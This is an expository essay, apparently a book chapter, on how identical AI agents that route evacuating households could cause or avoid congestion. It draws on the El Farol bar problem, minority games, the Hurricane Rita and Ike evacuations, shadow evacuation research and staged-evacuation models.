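The best rule for each copy depends on how many copies there are. Suppose that everyone who isn't using a copy takes road A with probability 0.6. If copies guide a tenth of the cars, they should all take road B, which improves the overall split from 60:40 to 54:46. Once they guide more than a sixth of the cars, sending them all to road B overcrowds it. If they guide half of the cars, each copy should take road B with probability 0.6. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, derive a general version of this threshold and show that copies must randomize more as their share grows. In their 11-agent pilot,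 a single agent running the stronger model had a slight and uncertain edge, but when six agents ran it, they did worse than the five weaker agents.

A small suspicion about the others can also make an agent stop flipping its coin. Hofstadter described "reverberant doubt", in which people waver because someone else might be wavering, and then realize that everyone else must be having the same thought. Suppose an agent suspects that the others will choose road A with probability 0.51. Road B now looks about 1.6 minutes faster, and an agent that responds only to its forecast will take it every time. If all 50 agents share the suspicion and respond this way, they all take road B. An agent that reasons about the shared rule would keep flipping its coin, but only if it trusted that the other cars were following copies of itself.

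An agent can benefit from knowing that it is a copy if it also knows roughly how many copies there are and what they know. It needs a private source of randomness too, because identical deterministic agents given the same inputs will always make the same choice.

### The bar problem and the minority game

Groups sometimes manage to spread out without any of this knowledge. In the best-known example, from *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people deciding separately each week whether to go to a night of music at El Farol, a real bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They don't communicate, and they know only the attendance in past weeks.

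No forecasting method can work if everyone uses it. "If all believe few will go, all will go," Arthur wrote, which makes the belief false. But many methods are reasonable. Suppose that attendance over the past five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects a repeat of last week predicts 35 and goes to the bar. Someone who has noticed a five-week cycle predicts 76, and someone who expects attendance to be as far above 50 as last week's was below it predicts 65, so both stay at home.

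Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of such predictors. Each week, people acted on whichever of their predictors had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. Individuals kept changing which predictor they trusted, but about 40% of the predictors in use forecast attendance above 60, and about 60% forecast attendance below that number.

This works because people hold different predictors. If 70 of the 100 people trusted predictors that forecast a crowd, only about 30 would come. Predictors that had forecast about 30 would then look accurate, so more people would use them and attendance would rise. But this can happen only if some people already hold those predictors. Arthur noted that if every predictor could only forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would show up every time.

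Arthur asked what would happen if everyone had the same set of predictors, but left the question for readers to answer. If people also score the predictors and break ties in the same way, they will always trust the same one, so either all 100 will go to the bar or none will. Attendance could still average 60 if everyone went three weeks in every five, but nobody would ever have a pleasant evening there. The average also makes the outcome for Arthur's varied population look slightly better than it was, because attendance kept fluctuating and some nights were too crowded. He expected smarter predictors to make no real difference, but he didn't test any.

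*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, a 1997 paper by the physicists Challet and Zhang, presents a simple version of the problem called the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. Players see only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after each possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible histories and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible tables. Each player receives a few tables at random, keeps track of how well each would have done, and uses the one with the best score.

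With 1,001 players, the number on each side fluctuated around half. The swings were smaller when players remembered eight rounds instead of six, and smaller still with ten. Large swings are wasteful because more players could have joined the winning side without turning it into the majority.

Longer memories helped because they gave the players more ways to differ. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, explain that the size of the swings depends on the ratio of possible histories to players. When this ratio is low, many players hold identical or very similar tables and move as a crowd. The swings are then larger than if everyone flipped a coin, and their variance grows with the square of the number of players, as it does in any large group whose choices have a fixed positive correlation.

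For players with two tables each, the swings are smallest at a ratio of about 0.34, where the group does substantially better than coin-flippers. At that ratio, roughly as many players follow a table as follow its opposite, so their choices cancel out. At much higher ratios, players rarely share a table, and the group behaves almost as if everyone were choosing at random.

The signal that players respond to doesn't have to mean anything. Yeung and Zhang report that replacing the real history with a random string leaves the swings almost unchanged, as long as every player sees the same string. In a crisis, even a useless announcement could therefore line up agents' choices if they all interpret it the same way.

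Challet and Zhang also tested something close to AI copies by regularly replacing the worst player with a clone of the best. The swings shrank over time when the clones mutated a little, but with perfect cloning, the population filled up with copies of one good player and showed what they called "tremendous waste". This happened even though the clones could act differently: each new clone started with blank scores, so two clones could rank the same tables differently. Copies of an AI model also accumulate different histories with their users, but the clones are a reason to doubt that these differences alone will spread out their choices.

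### When everyone corrects the same mistake

Players in these games can learn from experience, as commuters do. Kets reports that in several congestion experiments, human groups as a whole came remarkably close to the equilibrium split, although the individuals did not follow equilibrium strategies. It seems reasonable to hope that agents would also learn from congestion.

Problems arise when all the drivers learn at once. Suppose all 50 take road A on Monday and spend 100 minutes on it. Each concludes, correctly, that road B would have been faster. On Tuesday all 50 take road B, and on Wednesday they all go back. They could keep switching indefinitely, even though every driver is right each day about which road would have been faster the day before. Something similar happens in the minority game when too many players hold similar tables. If one side wins after a particular history, the other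 side tends to win the next time that history comes up, because the players have all raised their scores for the tables that picked the previous winner.

Learning more slowly avoids this. Suppose again that 47 drivers are on one road and three on the other, but each driver on the busier road switches with a probability of only one in ten. The expected number on that road falls from 47 to about 42 the next morning, then to 38, 34, 31, 28 and 25. Kets notes that the swings also shrink in the crowded version of the minority game if players don't always use their best-scoring table. A switching probability of 0.47 would even out the roads in a single morning, but to choose that number the drivers would need to know how many cars had been on each road.

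Commuters can take six mornings to adjust to one another, but a household leaves a burning town once. Its agent, like Hofstadter's friends, has no earlier round from which to learn what the others will do. An evacuation isn't always a single round, since the agent may be able to check the map several times, but another check helps only if it comes before the car is committed to a route. By the time the map shows the valley road in red, the cars already on it may have nowhere to turn round.

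Between fires, a company can study what went wrong and change its agent, but one update can reach every copy. If the company learns that the hill road stood empty during the last fire and updates the agent to use it, all the copies may take the hill road in the next one.

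## What happens when too many people evacuate at once

Evacuees can overwhelm their escape routes even when no AI is involved. *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) reports that nearly 3.7 million people left the Texas coast ahead of Hurricane Rita in September 2005. The evacuation itself led to more than 100 of the storm's at least 119 deaths. Baker called it the largest emergency evacuation in US history, a record since passed when about 5.5 million people left western Florida before Hurricane Milton in 2024 (*Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes*, 2026).

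### Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans less than a month before Rita and killed more than 1,200 people. Houston took in over 200,000 of those who fled, according to a 2026 Public Health Watch retrospective. Many Texans had therefore heard survivors' stories firsthand. The disaster researcher Michael Lindell said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane lessons*, published days after Rita, that Katrina had understandably "spooked" people.

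Forecasts of Rita's path kept moving up the coast, first to Corpus Christi and then to Houston. Three days before landfall, Governor Rick Perry told people on the coast between Corpus Christi and Beaumont that "now's the time to leave". Officials urged evacuation along a 300-mile stretch of Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015).

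Galveston is a low-lying island about 30 miles south of Houston, and most islanders had to drive through the Houston area to reach safety. Officials planned for them to leave first and for people farther north to follow. But many people who weren't under mandatory evacuation orders also left early. Even communities north of Houston began to empty, which put their cars on the road ahead of Galveston's. Local governments had no evacuation zones or maps at the time, according to Public Health Watch, so households had little way of knowing when it was their turn to leave.

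Two days before landfall, traffic was at a standstill on long stretches of the two main interstates. Other highways sometimes had more than five times their normal weekday traffic. One Houston man turned around after six hours on the freeway and drove the 20 miles home in 15 minutes. The inbound lanes were nearly empty because the state took more than a day to open them to outbound traffic, which required barricading over 100 ramps.

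In Texas, the jam also reduced the roads' capacity. Dozens of cars on the busiest routes broke down, ran out of petrol or were abandoned, and many of them stayed in the lanes. The two-road game doesn't include this effect, because each road in it responds to traffic in the same way however long the jam lasts.

### What the deaths were

Texas officials linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the storm reached the state. The Texas Tribune's breakdown lists 23 people who died in a fire on a bus carrying nursing home residents and ten who died from overheating. The heat deaths are most clearly connected to congestion, because the jam kept people in hot cars for up to a day. The bus fire could also have happened on an open road, although a shorter trip would have left less time for one to start.

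That leaves about 40 early deaths, and the published figures don't show how many of those people would have lived if traffic had moved. So the figure of more than 100 evacuation deaths is not a count of deaths from congestion, and moving millions of people, some of them very frail, is dangerous even on clear roads.

The totals also differ. US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita*, a compilation of published counts, lists 107 evacuation deaths from the Houston Chronicle and 90 from a medical study by Zachria and Patel. It also cites a National Hurricane Center report that put all deaths, direct and indirect, at 62. Public Health Watch gives 24 deaths in the bus fire instead of 23. Much of the difference probably comes from how each source classified indirect deaths. A heart attack on the road could count as an evacuation death, a storm death or neither.

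Even the lower counts of evacuation deaths far exceed the six or seven deaths Rita caused directly. Leaving may still have been the right decision, since the storm turned away from Galveston and Houston only after people had set out. Lindell called the evacuation successful, partly because officials had often been reluctant to order one in the past.

### Hurricane Ike

In 2008, three years after Rita, Hurricane Ike threatened Houston and Galveston. Evacuees' trips averaged six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 hours in the Rita evacuation, according to the Houston-Galveston Area Council, a regional body of local governments. One assessment counted 74 deaths in Texas, only seven of them before landfall.

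Texas was much better prepared by then. The governor had set up a task force on evacuation after the 2005 season, and state and local agencies were readier to reverse inbound lanes. Baker credits Texas's changes after Rita with better outcomes in later storms.

But only a little over 1.5 million people evacuated for Ike, roughly half the number who fled Rita, and fewer cars would have shortened the trips under any plan. Ike also didn't arrive weeks after a catastrophe in the next state, as Rita had, and tens of thousands of people refused orders to leave. Many of them stayed because they remembered Rita. In 2005, Eric Pallares of Houston had spent 25 hours on a drive to Dallas that normally took less than four. He stayed home for Ike, and his house took in a foot of water. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from planning, and the roads were clearer partly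 because some people stayed in danger.

### Shadow evacuation

Emergency planners call it a shadow evacuation when people outside the evacuation zone also leave. Researchers first described it in 1981 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the official advisory prompted people to leave a much larger area than intended.

The extra cars do harm when they use the same roads as people in greater danger. Suppose a highway from a coastal town passes an inland suburb, and the stretch beyond the suburb can carry 1,000 cars an hour. If 600 cars an hour join from the suburb, only 400 an hour can get through from the coast, and the queue grows back towards the town. The suburban families may be acting sensibly, because each knows that the storm could turn and that the road will only get busier. Their early departure can even help if the danger spreads, since they will already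 have gone.

Some specialists reject the usual description of Rita as a shadow evacuation. Wolshon, Herrera and colleagues (2020) wrote the most detailed recent study of shadow evacuation, *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They argue that most of Rita's extra evacuees believed they were inside the danger area because officials had described it so broadly. On this view, the orders and Katrina were mainly to blame, rather than people who ignored a clear boundary.

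The remedy depends on why people flee. If they flee because a warning is vague, a better warning should keep more of them at home. Wolshon and colleagues cite research that attributes the low share of shadow evacuees before Ike to effective warnings. If people flee because they have just seen a city flood, a clearer map may help less. Both reasons probably mattered in 2005, and neither implies that anyone acted foolishly.

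Shadow evacuation is also hard to measure after the fact. In 2005, a train accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, led officials to evacuate everyone within a mile. Researchers later found that 59% of residents between one and two miles away had also left. But more than half of those residents had been told directly to go, mostly by an automated phone call or an official at the door, so they were not shadow evacuees by the strict definition.

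### How researchers model an evacuation

To build an evacuation model, researchers have to work out who leaves, when they leave, where they go, which route they take and how the resulting traffic flows. An error in one step carries through to the later ones.

Modellers estimate how many people will leave from census counts, using surveys to estimate what share will go and in how many cars. Researchers can now use phone data to check these estimates against real movements. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) uses location data from the app to measure evacuation rates, departure times, delays and destinations in the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles.

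Modellers describe the timing with a departure curve, which shows the share of evacuees who have left by each point after the order. A steep curve means that most people leave at about the same time. Modellers estimate the curve by asking households how long they would need to get ready, or by using phone location data to see when people leave home.

Evacuees' destinations determine which roads fill up. Some evacuees go to public shelters, but three quarters of those in a University of Houston poll after Rita had planned to stay with family and friends. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) uses phone location data to model where people went.

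Routes are harder to model. A simple model fixes each car's route in advance. In dynamic traffic assignment, a more elaborate method, simulated drivers switch during the trip to whichever path looks best. Real drivers may not choose so well. In a survey with over 700 responses from California, Oregon and Colorado, Washington State University researchers found that many people don't necessarily use GPS navigation when they evacuate. The method can also make simulated drivers choose worse routes than real ones would. When Wolshon and colleagues tested their models, some simulated cars drove in circles inside the danger zone, probably because of the routing algorithm, and the team had to restrict the available paths.

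The last part is the movement of traffic. Detailed simulations follow each car as it accelerates, brakes, changes lanes and waits at junctions. Researchers compare the results with traffic counts from road detectors. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (2026) uses hourly counts over ten days before and around the landfall of each of three Florida hurricanes in 2024, along with records of crashes and other incidents.

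None of these sources is enough alone. Surveys can record why people left, but respondents may misremember what they did or may not do what they said they would. Road detectors count every car but can't distinguish evacuees from commuters. Phone data show where people went but not why, and the people tracked may not be representative of the population.

A model that fits one evacuation may fail in the next, because the forecast, the orders and the population will all have changed. The best test is to compare its predictions with behaviour that was not used to build it. Predictions of departure times do badly in such tests. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) used survey data on car access, preparedness, pets and other factors to predict how and when households left. It tried a standard regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. All three predicted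 the means of transport accurately, but departure timing remained difficult. The paper attributes this to circumstances on the day that the survey had not captured.

Households in that study reported their own departures, so some of the error may come from inaccurate answers. The result is still a problem for planners, because the departure curve largely determines how many cars reach a road at once, and household characteristics predict that curve poorly.

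### How much delay shadow evacuees cause

US nuclear plant operators must estimate how long it would take to evacuate the surrounding area, usually out to 10 miles. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, they should assume that 20% of people between 10 and 15 miles away will also leave. Wolshon and colleagues tested whether a different percentage would change the estimated evacuation time.

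They built three simulated areas with small, medium and large populations, using road networks from real plants adapted to represent each type of site. The number of cars leaving the ten-mile zone was 3,750 at the small site, 100,000 at the medium site and 162,500 at the large site. They varied only the share of people who left from the outer ring, and averaged the results of several runs. These shadow evacuees began leaving at the same time as everyone else.

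The table gives the hours and minutes until 90% and 100% of evacuees had left the ten-mile zone. The numbers of shadow cars for rates above 20% are calculated from the number at 20%.

| Site | Share leaving from the outer ring | Shadow cars | 90% out | 100% out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0 | 1:44 | 2:31 |
| Small | 20% | 1,500 | 1:44 | 2:31 |
| Small | 100% | 7,500 | 1:44 | 2:31 |
| Medium | 0% | 0 | 4:56 | 7:10 |
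| Medium | 20% | 15,000 | 5:00 | 7:36 |
| Medium | 30% | 22,500 | 5:11 | 7:21 |
| Medium | 40% | 30,000 | 5:13 | 7:32 |
| Large | 0% | 0 | 4:32 | 9:02 |
| Large | 20% | 30,000 | 4:40 | 9:00 |
| Large | 30% | 45,000 | 4:56 | 9:05 |
| Large | 40% | 60,000 | 5:21 | 9:28 |

At the small site, shadow evacuees used twice as many cars as official evacuees but delayed nobody, because the roads had room for all of them. The medium site was badly congested even with no shadow evacuation, and adding 30,000 cars made little difference to the total evacuation time. Full evacuation there took longer at 20% shadow evacuation than at 40%, but this is mostly noise. Repeated runs of the same medium model, differing only in their random draws, gave times from 7:05 to 7:40.

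Only the large site had a significant delay, which Wolshon and colleagues defined as at least 30 minutes or 25%. Going from 20% to 40% added 41 minutes to the time it took 90% of evacuees to get out. The time for the last evacuees changed less, because the congestion had begun to clear by then. More than half of the evacuees got out before the extra traffic affected them.

The delays also varied by direction. On the eastern side of the large site, where many people lived just outside the zone, the same increase added 55 minutes. A regional average can therefore hide a serious problem on one road.

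Shadow evacuation barely delayed the people closest to the plant. At the large site, raising it from zero to 40% added two minutes to the time for 90% of people to get more than two miles away, and 14 minutes for five miles. This is reassuring for a nuclear accident, where most of the risk of early health effects is near the plant. It would have been less reassuring in Texas, because these figures leave out any delay after a car crosses the two-mile or five-mile line, and Galveston's evacuees were already far from the island when they got stuck.

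Other research supports the finding that the effect depends heavily on the site. Wolshon and colleagues cite a review of evacuation studies for 48 plants that found raising the shadow share from 20% to 60% delayed the full evacuation by 30 minutes or more at only seven plants. But a 2012 NRC analysis (p. 84), highlighted in Government Technology's *Disaster Evacuation Behavior* (2013), found that evacuating everyone within 20 miles, instead of ten, raised the long-term cancer risk for people in the inner ten miles by delaying those closest to the plant. The two findings are compatible, because a full evacuation out to 20 miles puts far more cars on the road than an evacuation of 40% of the people in a five-mile ring.

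The 40% ceiling therefore matters a great deal. Wolshon and colleagues chose it partly because many people cannot easily leave on a winter weekday without an order. They calculated that schoolchildren and students, government workers and people who need help to evacuate made up 51% of the public, and they judged that at least 60% would be unable to take part. In earlier surveys, an average of 18% said they might leave, and the highest figure at any site was 40%. These are reasonable grounds for a local accident with clear instructions, but weaker for a week like Rita's, when people across a frightened region had days to leave.

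### People and copies

Rita had most of the ingredients of the valley road jam, but it can't show how much worse identical agents would have made it.

The Washington State University survey found that responses to evacuation orders varied with education, earlier evacuations, home insurance and whether the household had a plan. Departures spread out partly because some families leave at the first warning while others wait to see what their neighbours do. If every household follows advice from copies of the same agent, some of this variation could disappear, and departures could be concentrated in a much shorter period.

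The cars would not all leave at once. An agent can choose a route in a second, but the family still has to find the cat and collect a child from school, and some people will ignore the advice. Models built on past evacuations may therefore underestimate congestion in a town where many people use agents, but a model in which every car leaves at the same instant would overestimate it.

Agents could also prevent some of the problems Texas had during Hurricane Rita. Many evacuees ran into closed roads or ran out of fuel, and an agent with good information could have warned them. If every copy had the official evacuation boundary and advised families outside it to stay, shadow evacuation might almost disappear.

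The same uniformity could have the opposite effect. Suppose the estimated chance of flooding in a suburb rises from 9% to 11%. If residents' tolerance for risk is spread evenly, so that some leave at a 1% chance and others only when flooding is certain, the share who leave also rises from 9% to 11%. If they all follow copies of an agent that recommends leaving at 10%, the share jumps from zero to 100%. Homes on higher ground would get lower estimates, which would make the jump less abrupt, but next-door neighbours would usually get the same advice. The NRC's 40% ceiling is based on what people said they would do, so it is a poor guide to how many households would leave on a shared agent's advice.

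## When leaving in stages helps

In a staged evacuation, officials tell residents to leave zone by zone. Texas officials had planned a sequence before Hurricane Rita, but it broke down. Staging often doesn't get the last car out any sooner, even though it seems an obvious cure for a rush.

Suppose 60,000 cars share a road that can carry 5,000 an hour. If they all set out within three hours, 15,000 get through in that time and 45,000 are left in the queue. The queue then shrinks by 5,000 cars an hour, so the clearance time, from the order to leave until the last evacuee is out, is 12 hours. The queue averages 22,500 cars over those 12 hours, which adds up to 270,000 car-hours of waiting, or 4.5 hours per car.

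Now suppose officials spread the departures evenly over 12 hours. Nobody queues, because the road can take each car as it arrives, but the last car still gets out at hour 12. The average family leaves home 4.5 hours later than in the rush and reaches safety at the same time, so it waits at home instead of in the car. Waiting at home is better in a heatwave or when petrol is short, but it doesn't speed up the evacuation.

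Leaving in stages saves time if queues reduce how much traffic the road can carry, as they did in Texas when stranded cars blocked lanes. If the queue cuts the flow by a fifth from the start, the road carries 4,000 cars an hour and the rush takes 15 hours.

Leaving in stages also affects who gets out first. Suppose a storm surge will reach the coast at hour eight, and 15,000 of the cars belong to coastal households. If everyone leaves at once, those cars are mixed evenly with the others, so a quarter of the cars that escape are from the coast. If the coastal households leave first, all 15,000 of their cars are out by hour three.

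| Departures | Peak queue | Average delay on the road | Clearance time | Cars out by hour 8 | Coastal cars out by hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 hours, flow stays at 5,000 an hour | 45,000 | 4.5 hours | 12 hours | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Within 3 hours, queue cuts flow to 4,000 an hour | 48,000 | 6 hours | 15 hours | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Evenly over 12 hours, coast first | 0 | 0 | 12 hours | 40,000 | 15,000 |

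The staged plan in the table assumes that a car is always ready to fill the next space on the road, but a real plan may leave gaps. With three zones of 20,000 cars, and the road empty for half an hour before the second zone leaves and again before the third, clearance takes 13 hours. That is still faster than the 15 hours the rush takes, but if queuing did not reduce the flow, the rush would take only 12.

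### How much time staging saves

Chien and Korikanthimath (2007), in *Analysis and Modeling of Simultaneous and Staged Emergency Evacuations*, modeled this trade-off mathematically and concluded that staging can greatly reduce both evacuation time and delay. Korikanthimath's doctoral dissertation, *Analytical model for staging emergency evacuations* (2006), gives the details. In its simplest example, 20,000 cars start out evenly spread along a 15-mile road that can carry 2,000 cars an hour, and 350 cars an hour try to join from each mile.

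If everyone leaves together, 5,250 cars an hour try to join the road. Traffic slows to 13 miles an hour and the flow drops to 1,300 cars an hour, so it takes about 15.4 hours to get 20,000 cars through, not counting the drive itself. With three zones of five miles each, only 1,750 cars an hour join, they all get through, and the time falls to about 11.4 hours. With four zones, only about 1,310 cars an hour join, which leaves the road with spare capacity, and the time rises to about 15.2 hours. Adding zones continues to reduce delay on the road even after it starts to lengthen the evacuation.

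A more realistic version puts more people near the start of the road and has departures build up and tail off, with half of them made by 2.5 hours after the order. Korikanthimath measured the time until 90% of the cars were out:

| Cars | Road capacity (cars an hour) | All together | Best staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 6.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 18.9 hours | 11.7 hours |
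| 40,000 | 2,000 | 42.0 hours | 23.7 hours |
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 6.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 19.1 hours | 11.4 hours |

Staging made no difference when the road could handle the traffic without it. With 20,000 cars, it cut the evacuation time by more than seven hours and the average delay from about 7.3 hours to 19 minutes. Doubling the road's capacity by opening a lane on the other side helped even more, and staging brought no further improvement once that lane was open.

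The seven-hour saving depends on how much a jam reduces flow. In this model, a jam cuts it from 2,000 cars an hour to 788, while the staged plan averages about 1,370 over its 11.7 hours. If the jammed road could still carry 1,600 cars an hour, everyone leaving together would reach the 90% mark in roughly ten hours, sooner than with the staged plan. Korikanthimath suggests calibrating the model with traffic data from real evacuations, and the size of the saving on a particular road is a guess until someone does that for it.

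Whether leaving in stages helps also depends on the shape of the road network. Chen and Zhan (2008), in *Agent-based modelling and simulation of urban evacuation*, simulated individual vehicles on a grid of streets, a ring-shaped network and the actual roads of San Marcos, Texas. They compared telling everyone to leave at once with telling zones to leave in various orders, at several population densities. No strategy was best in every case. On a densely populated grid, alternating between non-adjacent zones helped, probably because neighbouring zones send their cars through the same junctions.

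Staging saved less time in a simulation of a real place, Galveston Island, which is a natural candidate for staging because it has few exits. Chen (2008), in *Microsimulation of hurricane evacuation strategies of Galveston Island*, found that the best staged plan cut the evacuation time by about an hour, and that a rapid response by residents does not necessarily make an evacuation effective. *Agent-based micro-simulation of staged evacuations* (2014), a later simulation of the island, used zones meant to relieve pressure at the start of the bridge to the mainland. Its staged plan outperformed a simultaneous evacuation when the interval between notices was right. Longer intervals could give the last vehicle a quicker trip without shortening the whole evacuation, for the same reason that gaps hurt in the 60,000-car example.

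Unlike these studies, *Effect of phased evacuations in megaregion highway networks* tests staging across several cities whose evacuees share highways. It relies on simulations, run at different levels of demand, because nobody has ever evacuated a whole megaregion. The paper cautions that phased evacuation doesn't suit every location or condition.

### Getting the right people out first

A plan can save lives without changing the clearance time. The NRC's *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3* (2007) therefore compared strategies by how many people would die from radiation, either soon after an accident or later from cancer. It modeled a hypothetical nuclear plant with 80,000 people spread evenly within ten miles. The 14 strategies included leaving immediately, leaving in stages, and sheltering for two, four or eight hours before leaving. The evacuations took between four and ten hours, and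 radiation began to escape 40 minutes or three hours after the alarm.

Staging ranked above an ordinary immediate evacuation in every case, though sometimes the difference was too small to matter. Part of this advantage was assumed. The software could not keep some people at home while others left, so the analysts represented staging by having people drive faster near the plant and slower farther away. In the four-hour evacuation, a household beside the plant covered its first two miles in about 18 minutes instead of 48, and still took four hours to travel the full ten miles. The study is good evidence that moving the nearest people sooner reduces deaths, but weaker evidence that staging would move them sooner, because the analysts assumed it would. The NRC says that staging typically leaves the total evacuation time unchanged, since the same cars use the same roads.

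Sheltering did better than staging when a large, short release began 40 minutes after the alarm. At least 11 of the 12 sheltering strategies ranked above staging, whatever the evacuation time. People who left straight away were on the road while the plume passed over, and the model assumed that people in cars would inhale 98% as much radioactive material as people outdoors. The figure for people in an ordinary house was 46% over two hours but 82% over eight, so they had to leave once the plume had passed. For this kind of accident, the NRC preferred immediate evacuation only if it would take less than about four hours.

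Staging also had mixed results in *An Agent-Based Evaluation of Varying Evacuation Scenarios in Merapi* (Jumadi, Carver and Quincey, 2019), which simulated evacuations around an Indonesian volcano. About 400,000 people evacuated when Merapi erupted in 2010. In the simulation, staging reduced congestion at the busiest time, but people's overall risk fell faster when everyone left together.

### What a staged plan depends on

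Staging needs enough warning for the last zone to get out before the danger reaches it. In the 60,000-car example, the inland households at the back of the sequence can wait safely if the surge stops at the coast. If the surge also reaches them at hour eight, 20,000 of their cars will still be there.

Planners also have to choose the right zones, and may need to change them as the wind shifts. In weather records from about ten nuclear sites, the NRC found that the wind often shifted by at least 30 degrees within ten hours, and at some sites it reversed. A zone that was safely upwind in the morning could be downwind by the afternoon. A ten-hour evacuation therefore needs someone to keep checking the forecast and to move zones up the sequence if the wind is expected to turn toward them.

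The order in which people leave can depend on more than their distance from the danger. Jumadi and colleagues also ranked communities by road access, population and demographics, and tested four orders that weighted these factors differently. Some people also need more help to leave. In the hurricanes of 2005, many hospitals and nursing homes had planned to use the same vehicles, and there weren't enough when they all had to evacuate at once. Leaving in stages could give a bus time to make a second trip.

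People must also be willing to wait their turn. Korikanthimath tested what would happen if some drivers in the second and third zones left early. When half the drivers in those zones left one hour early, the 90% time rose from 11.7 hours to 17, and only about a quarter of the saving remained. When they left five hours early, only 8% remained. Redrawing the zones to allow for these drivers recovered nearly all of the lost time. Even if nine in ten drivers left an hour early, a revised plan took only 12.3 hours. But to draw up that plan, officials would have to know in advance how many people would leave early, and how early.

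Real evacuations suggest that it is harder to get people to wait than to leave. After an explosion at a pesticide plant in Arkansas, officials told people within two miles downwind to evacuate and people two to three miles away to stay indoors. About 90% of the first group left, but so did 27% of the second. Many found the instructions confusing. Others relied on the smoke, the smell or what their neighbours said, and some lived in mobile homes that they could not have sealed well.

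Some staged evacuations have succeeded too. In 1979, Mississauga in Ontario evacuated about 218,000 people in stages. Before Hurricane Katrina, parishes in southern Louisiana coordinated their orders so that people in low-lying Plaquemines could start leaving before those in the parishes to its north. The NRC found some staging in 40% of the 50 large evacuations it studied. Across those 50, staging was associated with people refusing to leave, although it may not have caused the refusals. Perhaps some people who were told to wait concluded that the danger wasn't serious.

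Leaving in stages depends on working communications. A simultaneous evacuation needs one message, while a staged one needs a message to go, a message to stay, and further messages as each zone's turn comes. The people told to stay also need to know why, because many will leave if they hear only that their neighbours have been told to go.

### When waiting is worse

Holding people back is a mistake when the roads have room for them. Take the town with 4,000 cars and two roads that can each carry 1,000 an hour, and suppose a fire will arrive in one hour. The nearest 1,000 households need time to pack, so they leave at an even rate over the hour. If everyone else waits for them to finish, 1,000 cars escape and half the road space goes unused. If another 1,000 cars use that space, 2,000 escape, and the nearest households are not delayed.

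Officials also have to work out where the fire is going and decide which zones to call. For each minute that both roads stand empty while they do so, about 33 fewer cars can leave town. In a fire this fast, it makes sense to hold cars back only where a queue is forming.

The road may also close during the wait. A household can leave now on a route it knows is open, but if it waits three hours, it is relying on a forecast. The staging models that give the largest savings assume that the road stays usable until the last car has gone.

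### Staging with AI agents

The argument that copies of one agent could cause a disaster rests on five premises, and leaving in stages affects them differently. The first premise is that a road gets worse as more cars use it. Staging can't change that, but it can keep the number of cars low enough for traffic to flow well.

Leaving in stages can keep everyone from departing at once, even when all the agents receive the same signal at the same time. Officials could alert each zone separately, or they could send every agent the same timetable, with a separate departure time for each address.

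The timetable would also keep the agents from all responding to the signal in the same way. Identical copies could follow one deterministic rule, "leave at the time listed for this address", and departures would still be staggered because the addresses differ. No agent would need to choose a time at random or guess what the others will do.

Within a zone, however, the copies still all leave at once. Suppose the 60,000 cars are divided into 12 zones of 5,000, and each zone leaves exactly on the hour. Each departure creates a queue of 5,000 cars that takes an hour to clear, for an average delay of half an hour. Human households would soften this surge by being slow, but agents might make it worse by using the wait to make sure that the family had packed and the car had fuel. The NRC noticed the same problem with people who shelter first, because they get ready indoors and their cars all reach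 the road at once when the order comes. This is one way that a rapid response could make an evacuation worse, which was Chen's point about Galveston.

Software can solve this by using much smaller groups. If about 83 cars leave each minute, the average delay is half a minute. No county could phone 720 groups of households in turn, but it could send 60,000 agents a timetable in seconds, and each agent could follow it exactly. Families would still miss their slots, so the timetable would need some slack. A random delay within each zone would work nearly as well, much as it does for programs that retry a busy server. Separate schedules also made crashes rarer among the simulated trading agents.

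Staging gives agents time to see the combined result of their choices and correct it. If the first zone is slow to clear, agents in later zones can delay their users' departure. But agents that respond to the same traffic report can recreate the original problem. If the map shows a gap in traffic at hour two, when 50,000 cars are still waiting, and every agent sends its user to fill it, all 50,000 set out together. The county, or whoever runs the timetable, has to say which cars should fill the gap.

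No timetable can get 60,000 cars down this road in eight hours. A plan can only keep the flow at 5,000 an hour and determine which 40,000 cars get out, so an agent that serves one family may have good reason to refuse to wait.

Suppose the hazard will reach everyone at hour eight and a rush would cut traffic flow by a fifth. Before the county hands out departure times, each family has a 67% chance of escaping if all the agents keep to a timetable and a 53% chance in a rush, so every family should want the agents to cooperate. Then one family gets a slot at hour ten, which is too late to escape. If its agent tells it to leave immediately while the others keep to their slots, the family almost certainly escapes and delays each car behind it by less than a second.

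The timetable gives some drivers a reason to break it, which an equal split between two roads does not. Copies of the same agent serve the other families with late slots, so if one copy decides not to wait, the rest may too. In Korikanthimath's model, most of the saving disappeared when half of the later zones left early. Compliance among identical agents could be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on how the developer has told them to weigh their users' interests against everyone else's.

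Leaving in stages requires less sacrifice when the timetable is based on when the hazard will reach each family. If the hazard won't reach the family with the ten o'clock slot until hour 14, waiting is safe, and the family's agent can check that before agreeing. The agent has to trust both the forecast and other companies' agents to wait, and it could reasonably ask for evidence that each is reliable.

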